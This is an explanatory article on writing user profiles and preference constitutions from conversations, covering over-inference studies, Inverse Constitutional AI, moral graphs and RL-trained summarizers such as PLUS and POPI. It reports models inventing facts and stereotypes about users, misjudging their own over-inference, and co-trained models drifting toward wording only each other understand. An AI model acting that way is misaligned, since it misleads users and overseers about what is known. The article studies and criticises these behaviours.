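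Twelve models then carried out six tasks for each person. They wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend, chose a birthday gift, described the person's home and guessed what stressed the person most. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims from the answers and sorted them into four categories. A grounded claim restates one of the three facts, and a reasonable claim adds a single common-sense step. A stereotype relies on what people in some group are supposedly like. A fabricated claim has no basis in the facts. The over-inference rate is

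$$\text{over-inference rate} = \frac{\text{stereotypes} + \text{fabricated claims}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

The rate of over-inference ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B and averaged 41.6%. Fabrication was about three times as common as stereotyping. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

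The two-fifths figure is based on claims in finished answers, and some of the tasks practically require invention, so it doesn't show that two-fifths of a typical written profile is made up. A model that knows three facts about someone can't describe their home accurately, and 58% of the claims in those descriptions were over-inference. For birthday gifts, where the model could use a stated hobby, 27% were. Sun and colleagues also counted claims implied by the request itself, such as that a user who asks for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip.

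Models did much better in the part of the study that most resembles profile writing. Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer from the three facts, mark each item as stated or inferred, and explain their reasoning. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these items incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a looser standard than "unsupported", so the size of the gap between the two results is hard to interpret. But the result suggests that models can often separate stated facts from guesses when the prompt requires it. A system that builds its profile from the assistant's earlier answers would lose this advantage, because it would collect the guesses too.

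### Asking the model to check itself

After each task, the same model listed the claims in its answer and sorted them into the four categories. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the outside judge classed 49% that way. For Kimi K2.5, the model's figure was 58% and the judge's was 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to make more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60.

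This correlation covers only twelve models, and its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Sun and colleagues call the finding exploratory and suggest that some models apply the labels more strictly than others. The models and the judge also split the answers into claims differently. GPT-5.5 found an average of about 34 claims in each of its own answers, while the judge found 12.

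Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's own ratings could pick out the answers in which the judge found the most over-inference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.58 and 0.83. A model's doubts about a profile it has written may therefore help a person decide what to check first, but they are a bad reason to trust one model over another.

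### Eight rounds of memory

An unsupported claim does more harm if it stays in the profile and the model adds more. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had each model keep a memory of a user through eight rounds of conversation, with fields for observations, preferences, personality traits, demographic details and predictions. GPT-5.5's memory held an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. GPT-5.4-nano's average rose only from 14.5 to 15, largely because the model replaced most of its entries each round.

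The pilot covered only two fictional users, and its prompt favoured accumulation because the models had to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Sun and colleagues therefore put more weight on the differences between models than on the growth itself. The field for predictions probably encouraged guessing too.

The prompt allowed models to delete contradicted entries, but Sun and colleagues found no case where a model deleted an entry because it had been contradicted. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in round 7. The later remark may not directly contradict the entry, but it should at least have made the entry less certain.

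Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored item as stated, inferred (with a link to the evidence), or generated without evidence. They didn't test whether the labels reduce errors.

### Mara's profile, written twice

Suppose a profile writer receives Mara's six messages and the instruction to write a vivid portrait. A careless result might read:

> Mara is a busy software engineer who likes short answers. She is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. She books the cheapest trips, except when her elderly father comes along. She has a chronic illness.

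| Claim | Basis in the transcript | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | She debugs code at work | Inferred |
| Busy | None | Invented |
| Likes short answers | "Keep it short", during one debugging task | Inferred |
| Vegetarian | "I don't eat meat", three weeks before the steak | Inferred |
| Cares about animals | None | Invented |
| Books the cheapest trips | "Price first", about one work trip | Inferred |
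| Pays for comfort when her father comes | She said so about one trip | Inferred |
| Her father is elderly | None | Invented |
| Has a chronic illness | None; she was deciding whether to start a medicine | Invented |

Each of these claims goes beyond what Mara said. The inventions are easy to miss because they fit so well with the rest. Many people who give up meat do care about animals, and a father who needs a comfortable seat may well be old.

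A more careful prompt could read:

A profile of Mara should use only her own messages as evidence. The writer reads the assistant's replies only to understand what she meant. Each thing she asked for or said about herself gets one line, which keeps the situation and any words that express doubt. The writer puts her exact words beside the line and looks for messages that contradict it. The writer marks the line "stated" if she said it and "inferred" if the writer added anything, then lists what remains open under "unknown" without guessing at it.

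A profile that follows these instructions might look like this:

| Line | Quotation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| While debugging code, Mara wanted a short answer. | "Keep it short." | Stated |
| Before deciding whether to start a medicine, she wanted the full reasoning. | "Give me the full reasoning before I decide." | Stated |
| She probably wants the full reasoning before other health decisions. | Same words | Inferred |
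| In week 3, she said that she didn't eat meat. | "I don't eat meat." | Stated |
| In week 6, she said that she had cooked and enjoyed a steak. | "I cooked myself a steak on Saturday and really enjoyed it." | Stated |
| For a work trip, she put price before comfort. | "Price first. I can live without comfort." | Stated |
| For a trip with her father, she put comfort before price. | "Comfort matters more than price this time, my father is coming." | Stated |
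| She will probably want comfort again when her father travels with her. | Same words | Inferred |

> We don't know whether Mara eats meat now, whether she would pay for comfort with other companions, or how long she wants answers on subjects other than code and health.

This version contains nothing invented, but it is longer than the six messages it summarizes. It would save space only if the transcript were longer or the assistant received the lines without the quotations. The "unknown" entry matters most for the claim about meat. In Kwon's tests, attributing a claim to someone rarely made models more cautious, so an assistant might read "she said that she didn't eat meat" as a plain fact about her diet. Writing down the open question gives the assistant a reason to ask Mara before it suggests dinner.

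## Writing rules or a constitution from the transcript

The careful profile of Mara records that she once wanted a short answer while debugging, which doesn't help the assistant when she asks about a spreadsheet. A constitution has to cover the spreadsheet too. The rule "Choose the shorter answer" predicts her preference between any two answers that differ in length, so a profile writer can check it against what she preferred and drop it if it fails. However, two rules can conflict. A profile can include both the time Mara wanted a short answer and the time she wanted the full reasoning, but an assistant can't give her both at once.

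### Reactions as test cases

To test a rule, the profile writer needs cases in which Mara showed a preference. A conversation contains many, because she may accept, reject or correct each answer. Each reaction can become a short record of the request, the answer and what she did next.

Corrections are the most useful feedback. Suppose the assistant explains a bug at length, Mara writes "just the fix", and she then uses the three-line version. The transcript has two answers to one request and shows which she preferred. With a plain rejection, the transcript has only the answer she disliked, so the profile writer would have to invent a better one that Mara has never seen. Acceptance is harder to interpret, since "thanks" can mean that she liked the answer or gave up. If she changes the subject, it is probably best to record nothing.

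Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) built *ConstitutionMaker*, a tool that uses similar reactions. The user describes a chatbot and talks to it, and at each turn the tool shows three possible replies. The user can praise a reply, criticize it or rewrite it. After praise or criticism, a language model suggests three reasons why the reply is good or bad, and the user picks one or types another. The model then turns the reason into a rule, using the conversation so far to make it specific. After a rewrite, the model first identifies how the two versions differ, then bases the rule on that. The tool adds each rule to the chatbot's instructions, so the user can see its effect on the next replies.

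One participant told a travel chatbot that she was planning a week in Japan, and it immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She complained that the reply ignored the user's interests. The tool turned this complaint into a rule that when the user names a place, the chatbot should ask about their interests before offering an itinerary. The rule is more useful than the complaint because it specifies both what the chatbot should do and when.

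Fourteen employees of a large technology company spent 20 minutes with this tool and 20 minutes with a plain version, which showed one reply at a time and had them write the rules themselves. They averaged 6.8 rules per chatbot with the tool and 4.4 without it, and twelve of them preferred the tool. With the plain version, they mostly wrote rules when something went wrong. One said that when the chatbot is already doing the right thing, "it doesn't need a rule from me". In ordinary chats, users probably also comment mostly when something goes wrong. Mara complains about long answers but has no reason to mention a tone she likes, so a constitution based on her complaints could omit that tone.

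A rule derived from praise is more likely to be the model's guess than one derived from criticism. Of the 40 rules that came from praise, 37 started from a reason the model had suggested, whereas participants wrote their own reasons for 20 of the 28 rules that came from criticism. They may have found it easier to say what annoyed them than what pleased them. One participant praised the travel chatbot for asking about his budget before it recommended a destination. The tool made this a rule, and from then on the chatbot asked only about the budget.

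The participants role-played designers writing rules for other people, and Petridis and colleagues relied on the participants' impressions instead of counting how often the chatbot followed the rules. A current model would probably write better rules than the 2023 model, but a bare "thanks" still wouldn't show what Mara was thankful for.

### The steps of Inverse Constitutional AI

Inverse Constitutional AI doesn't ask people for reasons at all. Findeis and colleagues built it for pairwise comparisons, or choices between two texts. A transcript doesn't come in that form, so the profile writer would first have to turn Mara's reactions into pairs. The algorithm then looks for

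$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n.$$

Here c is a constitution of at most n rules, $p_o$ is the person's original choices, and $p_M(c)$ is the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. Nobody can check every possible list of rules, so the algorithm works in five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model looks at one comparison at a time and proposes rules that could explain the choice. By default it does this with two different prompts, one of which asks for rules about bad qualities, because a single prompt tends to produce too little variety.
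2. **Cluster.** Another model converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering method groups similar rules.
3. **Keep one per cluster.** The algorithm picks one rule at random from each group, which removes most of the duplicates.
4. **Test.** For each comparison, the language model decides which text each rule favours, or that the rule is not relevant. The algorithm counts how often each rule favours the text the person chose.
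5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops rules that don't help and rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong answers and keeps the top n.

The last two steps, testing and filtering, matter most. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues generated choices from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5 reproduced 38% of these choices without a constitution and 87% with one. When they skipped testing and filtering and picked candidate rules at random, it reproduced only 52%. A rule that plausibly explains one choice is often useless for the others. Removing duplicate rules made no consistent difference.

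A constitution is most useful when the person's taste differs from the model's. Findeis and colleagues tested GPT-4o on ordinary human preferences between chatbot answers. It matched 73% of new choices without a constitution and 68% with one, so the rules, if anything, made it less accurate. When every choice was reversed, a constitution raised agreement from 27% to 66%. These models are now old, and the pattern matters more than the exact figures. For Mara, it suggests writing rules only for preferences that a good assistant wouldn't guess.

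The evidence that the method works for individuals is thin. Findeis and colleagues tested it on two users of a public chatbot site, selected because their preferences differed. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched ten of the first user's 12 choices. With three rules written for that user, it matched about 11 on average. For the second user, who had made nine choices, the average rose from eight to eight and a half. The rules were tested on the same choices that had produced them, so the gains may not carry over to new choices.

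### Adding conditions to a rule that fails

Clifford and colleagues tested the method with six models on three collections of choices. Besides the disagreements over how to combine and interpret rules, they found that the usual scores for a single rule, coverage and accuracy, are poor predictors of how well the whole list will work. Coverage is the share of comparisons to which the rule applies, and accuracy is the share of those in which it favours the preferred text.

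A good score for the whole list also doesn't show that its rules are the real reasons for the choices. Two models wrote lists from the same collection of choices, and each list reproduced about 66% of new choices. One list favoured answers that showed an understanding of the user's concern and considered relationships, while the other favoured more detailed cleaning steps and practical advice about cash flow.

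Many of the original rules applied to almost nothing or were too vague to settle a case. Clifford and colleagues therefore added a refinement step, which they call ICAI+, that tests each candidate rule on up to 100 comparisons and discards it early if it applies to almost none of them. In most of their runs, it also discarded rules that were right less than 55% of the time and accepted those that were right more than 65% of the time. A rule between these limits goes back to the model with some comparisons it got wrong and some it got right. The model looks for what the failures have in common, then adds a condition or an exception to correct them while keeping the correct results. The revised rule has to pass the same test.

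In a pair of sample lists, none of the first ten original rules has a condition or an exception, while six of the first ten refined rules do. One refined rule calls for concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The exception in another is redundant, because the rule calls for accurate instructions in general and for accuracy when correctness is the main concern.

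| Average over all models and collections | Original rules | Refined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a rule, on the choices used to write it | 14% | 51% |
| New choices reproduced when a model reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| New choices reproduced by majority vote of the rules | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| New choices reproduced when the most accurate applicable rule decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Agreement between the model and the majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |

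The refined rules apply much more widely, but they improve the predictions of a model that reads the whole list by only one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The gain is larger for the majority vote, which can use only the written rules. With the original list, the model probably used its own judgement where no rule applied, and the refined list leaves fewer such cases. So refinement makes the constitution a more accurate account of how the model decides. That would help Mara, since she can correct a written rule but not a model's unstated judgement.

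Part of the improvement comes from discarding bad rules early. But Clifford and colleagues found that lists of ten rewritten rules reproduced significantly more choices than lists of ten that had passed the same filter without rewriting. Refinement raised agreement between different models on how to interpret a rule by less than one percentage point. All these figures come from collections that pool many people's choices. One person's choices may be more consistent, but there are far fewer of them to learn from.

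### Five rules for Mara

A person can write conflicting rules without noticing. One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues asked a travel chatbot for dog-friendly hotels, got three, and wrote a rule asking for at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted help with a final decision and wrote a rule asking for only one. The chatbot then alternated between the two rules. He presumably wanted ten while browsing and one when ready to choose, but he didn't include those conditions in the rules.

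Suppose that several months of Mara's conversations yield 20 reactions, and the profile writer turns each into a pair of answers, one of which she preferred. Nine pairs are about code, five about health decisions, three about work trips, one about a trip with her father and two about dinner. The answers about travel and dinner are equally long, so a rule about length doesn't apply to them. The profile writer tests five candidate rules:

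| Rule | Applies to | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the shorter answer. | 14 | 10 | 4 | 71% | +6 |
| 2. For a health decision, choose the full reasoning. | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | +3 |
| 3. For a work trip, choose the cheaper option. | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | +3 |
| 4. When her father travels with her, choose the more comfortable option. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | +1 |
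| 5. Choose the recipe without meat. | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

The filter in Inverse Constitutional AI would drop the recipe rule because it does no better than a guess. It would also drop the rule about Mara's father, which applies to only one case in 20, below the 10% limit. That limit makes sense for thousands of choices by strangers, where a very narrow rule often arises by chance. In a personal constitution, it removes a preference that Mara stated outright, along with her reason. The profile writer should keep such a rule however few cases it covers.

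Rules 1, 2 and 3 remain, and between them they apply to 17 pairs. Rules 1 and 2 conflict in all five health cases, where the answer with the full reasoning is also the longer one. Mara preferred the longer answer in four. In the fifth, she was on her way into the pharmacy and wanted the short answer.

| Way of settling the conflict | Code (9) | Health (5) | Work trips (3) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
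| Rule 1 comes before rule 2 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Rule 2 comes before rule 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Each rule has one vote | 9 | 5 ties | 3 | 12, with 5 undecided |

Inverse Constitutional AI lists rules in order of right answers minus wrong ones, which puts rule 1 first. If the assistant treats that list as an order of priority, it will give Mara short answers about her health because she likes short answers about code. Ranking by accuracy, as Clifford and colleagues do in one of their tests, narrowly avoids this mistake by putting rule 2 ahead of rule 1. If Mara had preferred the short answer in one more health case, rule 1 would have had an accuracy of 79% and rule 2 of 60%, and the order would have reversed, even though rule 2 would still have been right in three of the five cases where the two conflict. The profile writer should therefore order two rules by looking only at the cases where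 they disagree.

Rewriting rule 1 also resolves the conflict. "Choose the shorter answer, unless it bears on a health decision" applies to nine pairs and gets all of them right, so it no longer matters which rule comes first. But the refinement step would probably not have made this change, because rule 1 was already right 71% of the time, above the usual limit for rewriting, even though it was wrong about most of Mara's health questions. Checking accuracy separately in each area can reveal a rule that does well overall but fails where mistakes do the most harm.

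An order is also easy for Mara to follow. She reads down the list until she reaches a rule that applies, then follows that rule. Clifford and colleagues show that an order is much simpler than a majority vote when both are written as trees of yes-or-no questions. For d rules, an order needs at most 2d + 1 endpoints, while an exact majority vote needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$. With 29 rules, that is at most 59 endpoints against at least 16,384. Still, the vote reproduced slightly more choices in their tests, perhaps because it combines many weak rules instead of relying on one. An order seems better suited to a short personal constitution in which each rule has a clear condition.

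The score of 16 out of 17 is inflated because the rules were tested on the same reactions they came from. Clifford and colleagues found that the majority vote with their original rules reproduced 69.5% of the choices used to write and select the rules, but only 60.7% of new ones. The drop could be larger with 20 reactions instead of several hundred.

### Asking the person which value comes first

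Five health cases are not much evidence for how to rank the rules, and Mara could say which rule should take priority if asked. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people this kind of question in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Their method, moral graph elicitation, is meant to produce one set of values for a whole population, but it begins with a private conversation.

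GPT-4 asks the participant what a chatbot should consider when it answers a difficult request, such as one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. People often reply with a slogan or a rule. The model then asks what they pay attention to when they make such a choice themselves, or about a time they lived by that value or someone they admire for it. Its instructions are to leave out anything that matters only as a means. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend needs it to be open, but that isn't a value. Whether the place allows an intimate conversation is closer to one.

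The result is a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to pay attention to. Participants edit the card until they are satisfied. Of 500 American participants, 97% produced a card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

A card about Mara's trips with her father might have the assistant look for parts of the journey that would tire him and for chances to rest. This would help if they took a train or a ferry, for which the rule "choose the more comfortable seat" might be too narrow. But the card is harder to test than a rule, because two flights might suit it in different ways, and then it doesn't predict which one Mara would book.

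The next stage determines which value has priority. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the other or balance it with further concerns. GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most of them agree, an arrow links the two values in that context. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

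The 500 participants produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The arrows rarely contradicted one another, and Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small loop, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value. About 4% of the time, they could not resolve a conflict between two values, so they omitted it from the graph and left the choice to the model.

An arrow applies only in its context, so arrows are more flexible than a single numbered list. For Mara, full reasoning could outrank brevity when she is deciding about a treatment, but brevity could outrank full reasoning when she is standing in a pharmacy. That would explain the one health case that rule 2 got wrong.

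The results show that people accepted the method, but not that it predicts what they will choose. In a survey, 89% said that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph. They acknowledge that the stories could bias the votes, since GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. A newer, more persuasive model could increase this bias.

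For one person, the story is unnecessary. The assistant can show Mara a real conflict from her own transcript:

> You wanted the full reasoning when you asked about the medicine, but the short answer at the pharmacy. Which should I give you the next time you ask about your health, and what would change your mind?

No one has tested this version, but it takes little of Mara's time. Her answer would give the profile writer an order and probably a condition on it. The writer can then quote her beside the rule, so later readers know she chose the order herself.

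## Training a model to write better profiles

A prompt can require quotations and conditions, but whoever writes the prompt has to guess which of Mara's preferences the assistant will need next month. A profile that is mostly about her cooking could be entirely accurate and still useless if her next ten requests are about code. The untrained model misjudged what would be needed when it left out whether a user preferred cats or dogs.

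Several research groups train a model to write profiles that help predict a person's later choices. They give each profile to a predictor, check its guesses against held-out judgements, and use the result to train the model that wrote the profile. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many texts, receives a score for each (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring texts become more likely. This suits profiles because nobody has to write a correct one for the model to copy. The model trains on thousands of other people's choices and can then write Mara's profile from her transcript alone.

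### PLUS, step by step

Nam and colleagues, who presented their paper at ICLR in 2026, call their method PLUS, short for Preference Learning Using Summarization. It trains two small language models together. One is the profile writer. The other is a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score and serves as the predictor. Every round of training has six steps:

1. The program draws a batch of examples. Each contains part of a person's past conversations and a separate pair of answers, of which the person chose one.
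2. The profile writer reads the past conversations and samples a summary. Sampling involves chance, so the same conversations can produce different summaries.
3. The reward model reads the summary and scores both answers.
4. The scores imply a probability for the person's real choice. The logarithm of that probability is the writer's reward.
5. The program adjusts the writer so that summaries with higher rewards become more likely.
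6. The program then holds the writer fixed and trains the reward model to predict the same choices from the summaries.

Both models work to reduce the same quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(A\mid z) - r_\phi(B\mid z)\big)\Big], \qquad z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c).$$

A is the answer the person chose, B is the one they rejected, and c is their past conversations. $\pi_\theta$ is the profile writer, with adjustable weights θ, and z is a summary sampled from it. $r_\phi$ is the score from the reward model, which has weights φ, and σ is the function from the first section that turns a difference in scores into a probability. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples and sampled summaries. The part in square brackets is the reward for a single summary. It is always negative, and values closer to zero are better.

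Suppose Mara is debugging code and prefers the short answer to the long one. These invented scores show how the reward treats three possible summaries:

| Summary | Score of short answer minus score of long one | Probability of her real choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wants short answers while debugging" | 2 | 88% | −0.13 |
| "Values clear and helpful answers" | 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
| "Wants every fix explained in full" | −2 | 12% | −2.13 |

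The vague summary scores much higher than the wrong one. With these scores, a specific line scores higher on average than a vague one only if it is right more than about 70% of the time. A writer trained this way should learn to be specific only when the conversations support it.

The writer receives its reward only when the summary is complete, so the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has to estimate how much each word contributed. PPO also limits how far the writer can change in one update. Nam and colleagues chose PPO partly because the reward model keeps changing, so the same summary can receive a different reward in the next round.

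### The results of PLUS

The table shows how often the reward model picked the answer the person preferred. In the last column, it received a statement of the person's preferences instead of a summary.

| Test | No information about the person | Summary by untrained writer | PLUS summary | Preferences stated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog lovers | 44.2% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Simulated users who value helpfulness or honesty | 58.1% | 59.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
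| Simulated users who value some of four qualities | 53.5% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 70.6% |
| Real people, new conversations | 59.8% | 61.3% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Real people the models had not seen in training | 62.9% | 62.3% | 59.7% | 62.3% |

Nam and colleagues claim an improvement of 11 to 77% over a reward model that treats everyone alike. The 11% is a relative gain, from 56.25% to 62.45% accuracy on the four qualities, with a larger reward model than the one in the table. The 77% is for the cats and dogs test, but it doesn't match the published results, where accuracy rises by 56 percentage points, or 126%. That test is also easy. A model that knows nothing about the person can only guess, but one that simply read the person's past choices scored 100%.

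The second and third tests are better evidence for training the writer. When Nam and colleagues trained only the reward model and had GPT-4o write the summaries, accuracy on the helpfulness and honesty test was 59.3%, about ten points below that of two much smaller models trained together. On the four qualities, GPT-4o's summaries came within about a point. When they trained only the writer and kept the reward model fixed, accuracy was between 42% and 54%, so the reward model also has to learn to use the summaries. The rejected answers mattered little, which is good for Mara, whose transcript contains few pairs. When the writer saw only the answers people had chosen, accuracy fell by one point on the helpfulness and honesty test and didn't fall on the four qualities.

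The users in these tests were simulated, and the test sets leave out pairs of answers on which all types of user agree. The last two rows use real people, whose disagreements are less clear-cut. They come from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and various chatbots. PLUS gained three points on new conversations with people whose other conversations were in the training data. In the last row, which covers 308 new people and so is closest to the case of a new user like Mara, it did worse than the model that ignored who the user was. Nam and colleagues suggest that the dataset is too small for such varied people, and that the impersonal model does well by predicting what most people prefer.

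Summaries of these 308 new users still helped GPT-4o predict their choices, raising its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or without them. Summaries may help better predictors less, but two models are too few to show a trend.

### Who judged the wins

With PLUS summaries, GPT-4.1's answers beat its default ones 69% of the time, close to the 72% already mentioned for GPT-4o. The judge was another reward model, which read the person's survey ratings of eight qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety. The project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, calls this judge an "oracle".

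The survey ratings come from the users, and the summary writer had no access to them. But the last column of the table gives reason to doubt a judge that relies on such ratings. A reward model given these ratings picked the new users' actual choices only 62.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model given no information about them.

Some of the personalized answers also mention the preference openly, such as one about welfare cuts that refers to "the importance you place on safety". A judge that has just read a high rating for safety might favour that phrase, but the person might find it strange.

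### Other ways to reward a prediction

*RLPF* (Google DeepMind, 2024) used a simpler reward. A small model summarized a person's last 50 films, books or places. A larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, read the summary and tried to pick the person's next choice from four options. The summary earned one point if the pick was correct and none if it was wrong, plus a separate bonus for brevity. Gemini stayed fixed during training. This reward is noisier than the one in PLUS because a summary with no information would still earn the point about a quarter of the time by chance.

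The trained summaries still improved predictions of the next choice by an average of 13% over the same model's untrained summaries, and by 12% over the full list of 50 items. Training with the prediction reward also beat training on Gemini's ratings of each summary for coherence, accuracy and coverage by 22%, which suggests that a model can rate a summary highly even when the summary is of little use for prediction.

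Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, drop the separate predictor and take the reward from the model that writes the answers. In the first stage of their training, the reward for a summary z is

$$R(z) = \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x,z)}{\pi(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x,z)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Here x is a request, $y_c$ is the answer the person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. π is the probability that the answering model would write a given answer, with or without the summary, and β sets how much the differences affect the score. A summary scores well if it raises the probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. The writer produces eight summaries for the same person, and training favours those that score above the group's average. An optional second stage trains the answering model to use the summaries better.

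The average loss, which is the average reward with its sign reversed, has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = G + C - I(Y; z \mid x).$$

Y indicates which of the two answers the person prefers. $I(Y; z \mid x)$ is the mutual information, or how much z reduces uncertainty about Y when the request x is already known. G is the gap between the probabilities the answering model implies and the true ones, and C is a constant. A line such as "Mara wants correct code" adds nothing to the information term, since any request for code already implies it. The summary also affects G, so, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the writer could lower the loss with wording that happens to suit the one model it trained with.

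Liu and colleagues reward a summary based on the probability that a fixed model gives to the person's real choice, and add credit if the summary later proves a good basis for updates. Before this training, they prepare their writer with 540,000 examples. To make each example, they give a model part of someone's history and the options in a later choice, but not the option the person took. The model writes a summary of the preferences relevant to that choice, and they discard the summary if another model can't predict the choice from it. They then merge the surviving summaries into one and check that it predicts most of the choices.

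Someone who can't train a model could use this part of the method alone. An ordinary model could write several drafts of Mara's profile from half of her 20 reactions, and the draft that best predicts the other half would become her profile. With so few reactions, though, the result would depend heavily on luck. If eight drafts each had a 60% chance of predicting any given reaction, and their errors were independent, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one draft got eight or more out of ten right. Showing that the winning draft is really better would require testing it on new reactions.

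### Length and readability

Training often makes the summaries shorter, even when the reward doesn't explicitly favor brevity. On ELIX, a benchmark of explanations for simulated users at five levels of education, POPI's average summary shrank from 536 tokens to 53. On the other two benchmarks with simulated users, summaries of about 530 tokens shrank to 321 and 200. Chen and colleagues suggest that material with no predictive value doesn't increase the reward, so training does little to preserve it.

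The 53 tokens are the best case. Other settings of the same training produced ELIX averages between 119 and 198 tokens. On one part of AlignX, a benchmark based on forum discussions, the trained summaries were longer than the untrained ones. The other methods control length more directly. The brevity bonus in *RLPF* helped cut the text to about a quarter of the full history, and the PLUS prompts set a limit of 50 or 100 words.

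Shortness alone doesn't explain POPI's gains. Chen and colleagues told the untrained writer to keep its ELIX summaries short, and they averaged 79 tokens. With these summaries, the answering model's replies won 47.5% of comparisons against its replies without a summary, almost the same as with the untrained writer's long summaries. With the trained writer's summaries, its replies won 63.8%.

Reinforcement learning can also produce text that works on a model but makes no sense to a person. Three of these methods discourage this with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing. Chen and colleagues found that 99.8% of the tokens in POPI's summaries were among the 50,000 most frequent English words, and they found no strings of symbols or repeated letters. For *RLPF*, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared summaries from before and after training on factuality, readability and how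 well they generalized from the raw history, and chose the later ones up to 85% of the time.

These checks rule out gibberish, but a profile written in ordinary words can still be poor. A PLUS summary of one real person describes preferences that "lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity". The next sentence begins "The assistant prefers clear explanations", which attributes the user's preference to the assistant. Few people would object to this profile, but it is too generic for most people to recognize themselves in it.

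### Using the summaries with other models

Mara may change assistants, so her profile should work with a model that had no part in the training. Chen and colleagues tested this most thoroughly. They gave POPI's summaries to eight other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, and compared each model's answers with those it gave without any information about the user. GPT-4o judged the answers against a description of the simulated user. In the table, 50% means the information made no difference.

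| Average win rate over eight models | User's past choices in full | Untrained summary | POPI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations (ELIX) | 63.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% |
| Reviews | 62.9% | 54.3% | 79.9% |
| Roleplay | 43.0% | 47.6% | 52.6% |

POPI summaries helped on average, but not in every case. In roleplay, Claude 4 Sonnet won only 38% of comparisons when given a POPI summary, so it would have done better without one. In explanations, DeepSeek-R1 did better with the user's full past choices (79%) than with the summary (71%). The full choices took up about 3,000 tokens, so the summary still gave the model much less to read. But a capable model can sometimes find more in the full choices than a 3-billion-parameter model put into the summary.

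Liu and colleagues also report gains when other models read their summaries, from 0.76% to 8.70% depending on the task and the model. *RLPF* instead tested transfer to other tasks or datasets, with Gemini 1.0 Pro still reading the summaries, and the trained summaries beat the untrained ones in 16 of 19 cases. A model trained to predict the next choice directly, without a summary, scored 94% on that task and zero on the others.

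Researchers disagree about whether to train the reader together with the writer. PLUS depends on training them together. When Chen and colleagues alternated between training their two models, the summaries grew to an average of 2,048 tokens, nine times as long as before. With these summaries, the original answering model won only 17% of comparisons, against 53% with summaries written for a fixed reader. The two models had apparently adapted to each other in ways that did not help any other reader.

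PLUS summaries did help GPT-4o, so training both models doesn't always have this effect. The limit of 50 or 100 words may have prevented it, since a private code has less room to develop in a few sentences. Chen and colleagues call their alternating version naive because it put no such constraint on the two models. For a profile that different assistants will use, training against a fixed reader seems safer, and training against several might be safer still.

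### Stereotypes and unwelcome wording

These methods reward any text that helps the predictor answer correctly. Suppose people who ask for full reasoning before they take a medicine are often anxious about their health. The line "Mara is an anxious patient" could then receive as much reward as "Mara wants the full reasoning before a health decision", even though she never said she was anxious and might resent the description. Guesses about age, sex or education could enter a profile in the same way.

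POPI's samples show how this might look. The trained writer's profile of a simulated preteen includes a preference for "child-centric language", which a real twelve-year-old could find insulting. It also describes the preferred answers as ones that "may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy", though hardly anyone would ask for inaccuracy. The profile is still good by the benchmark's standards, because the simulated user is defined by a school level and a description of the group is therefore the right answer. Training also corrected a worse mistake in the summary for the youngest user, an elementary school child, whom the untrained writer had described as preferring formal, structured language.

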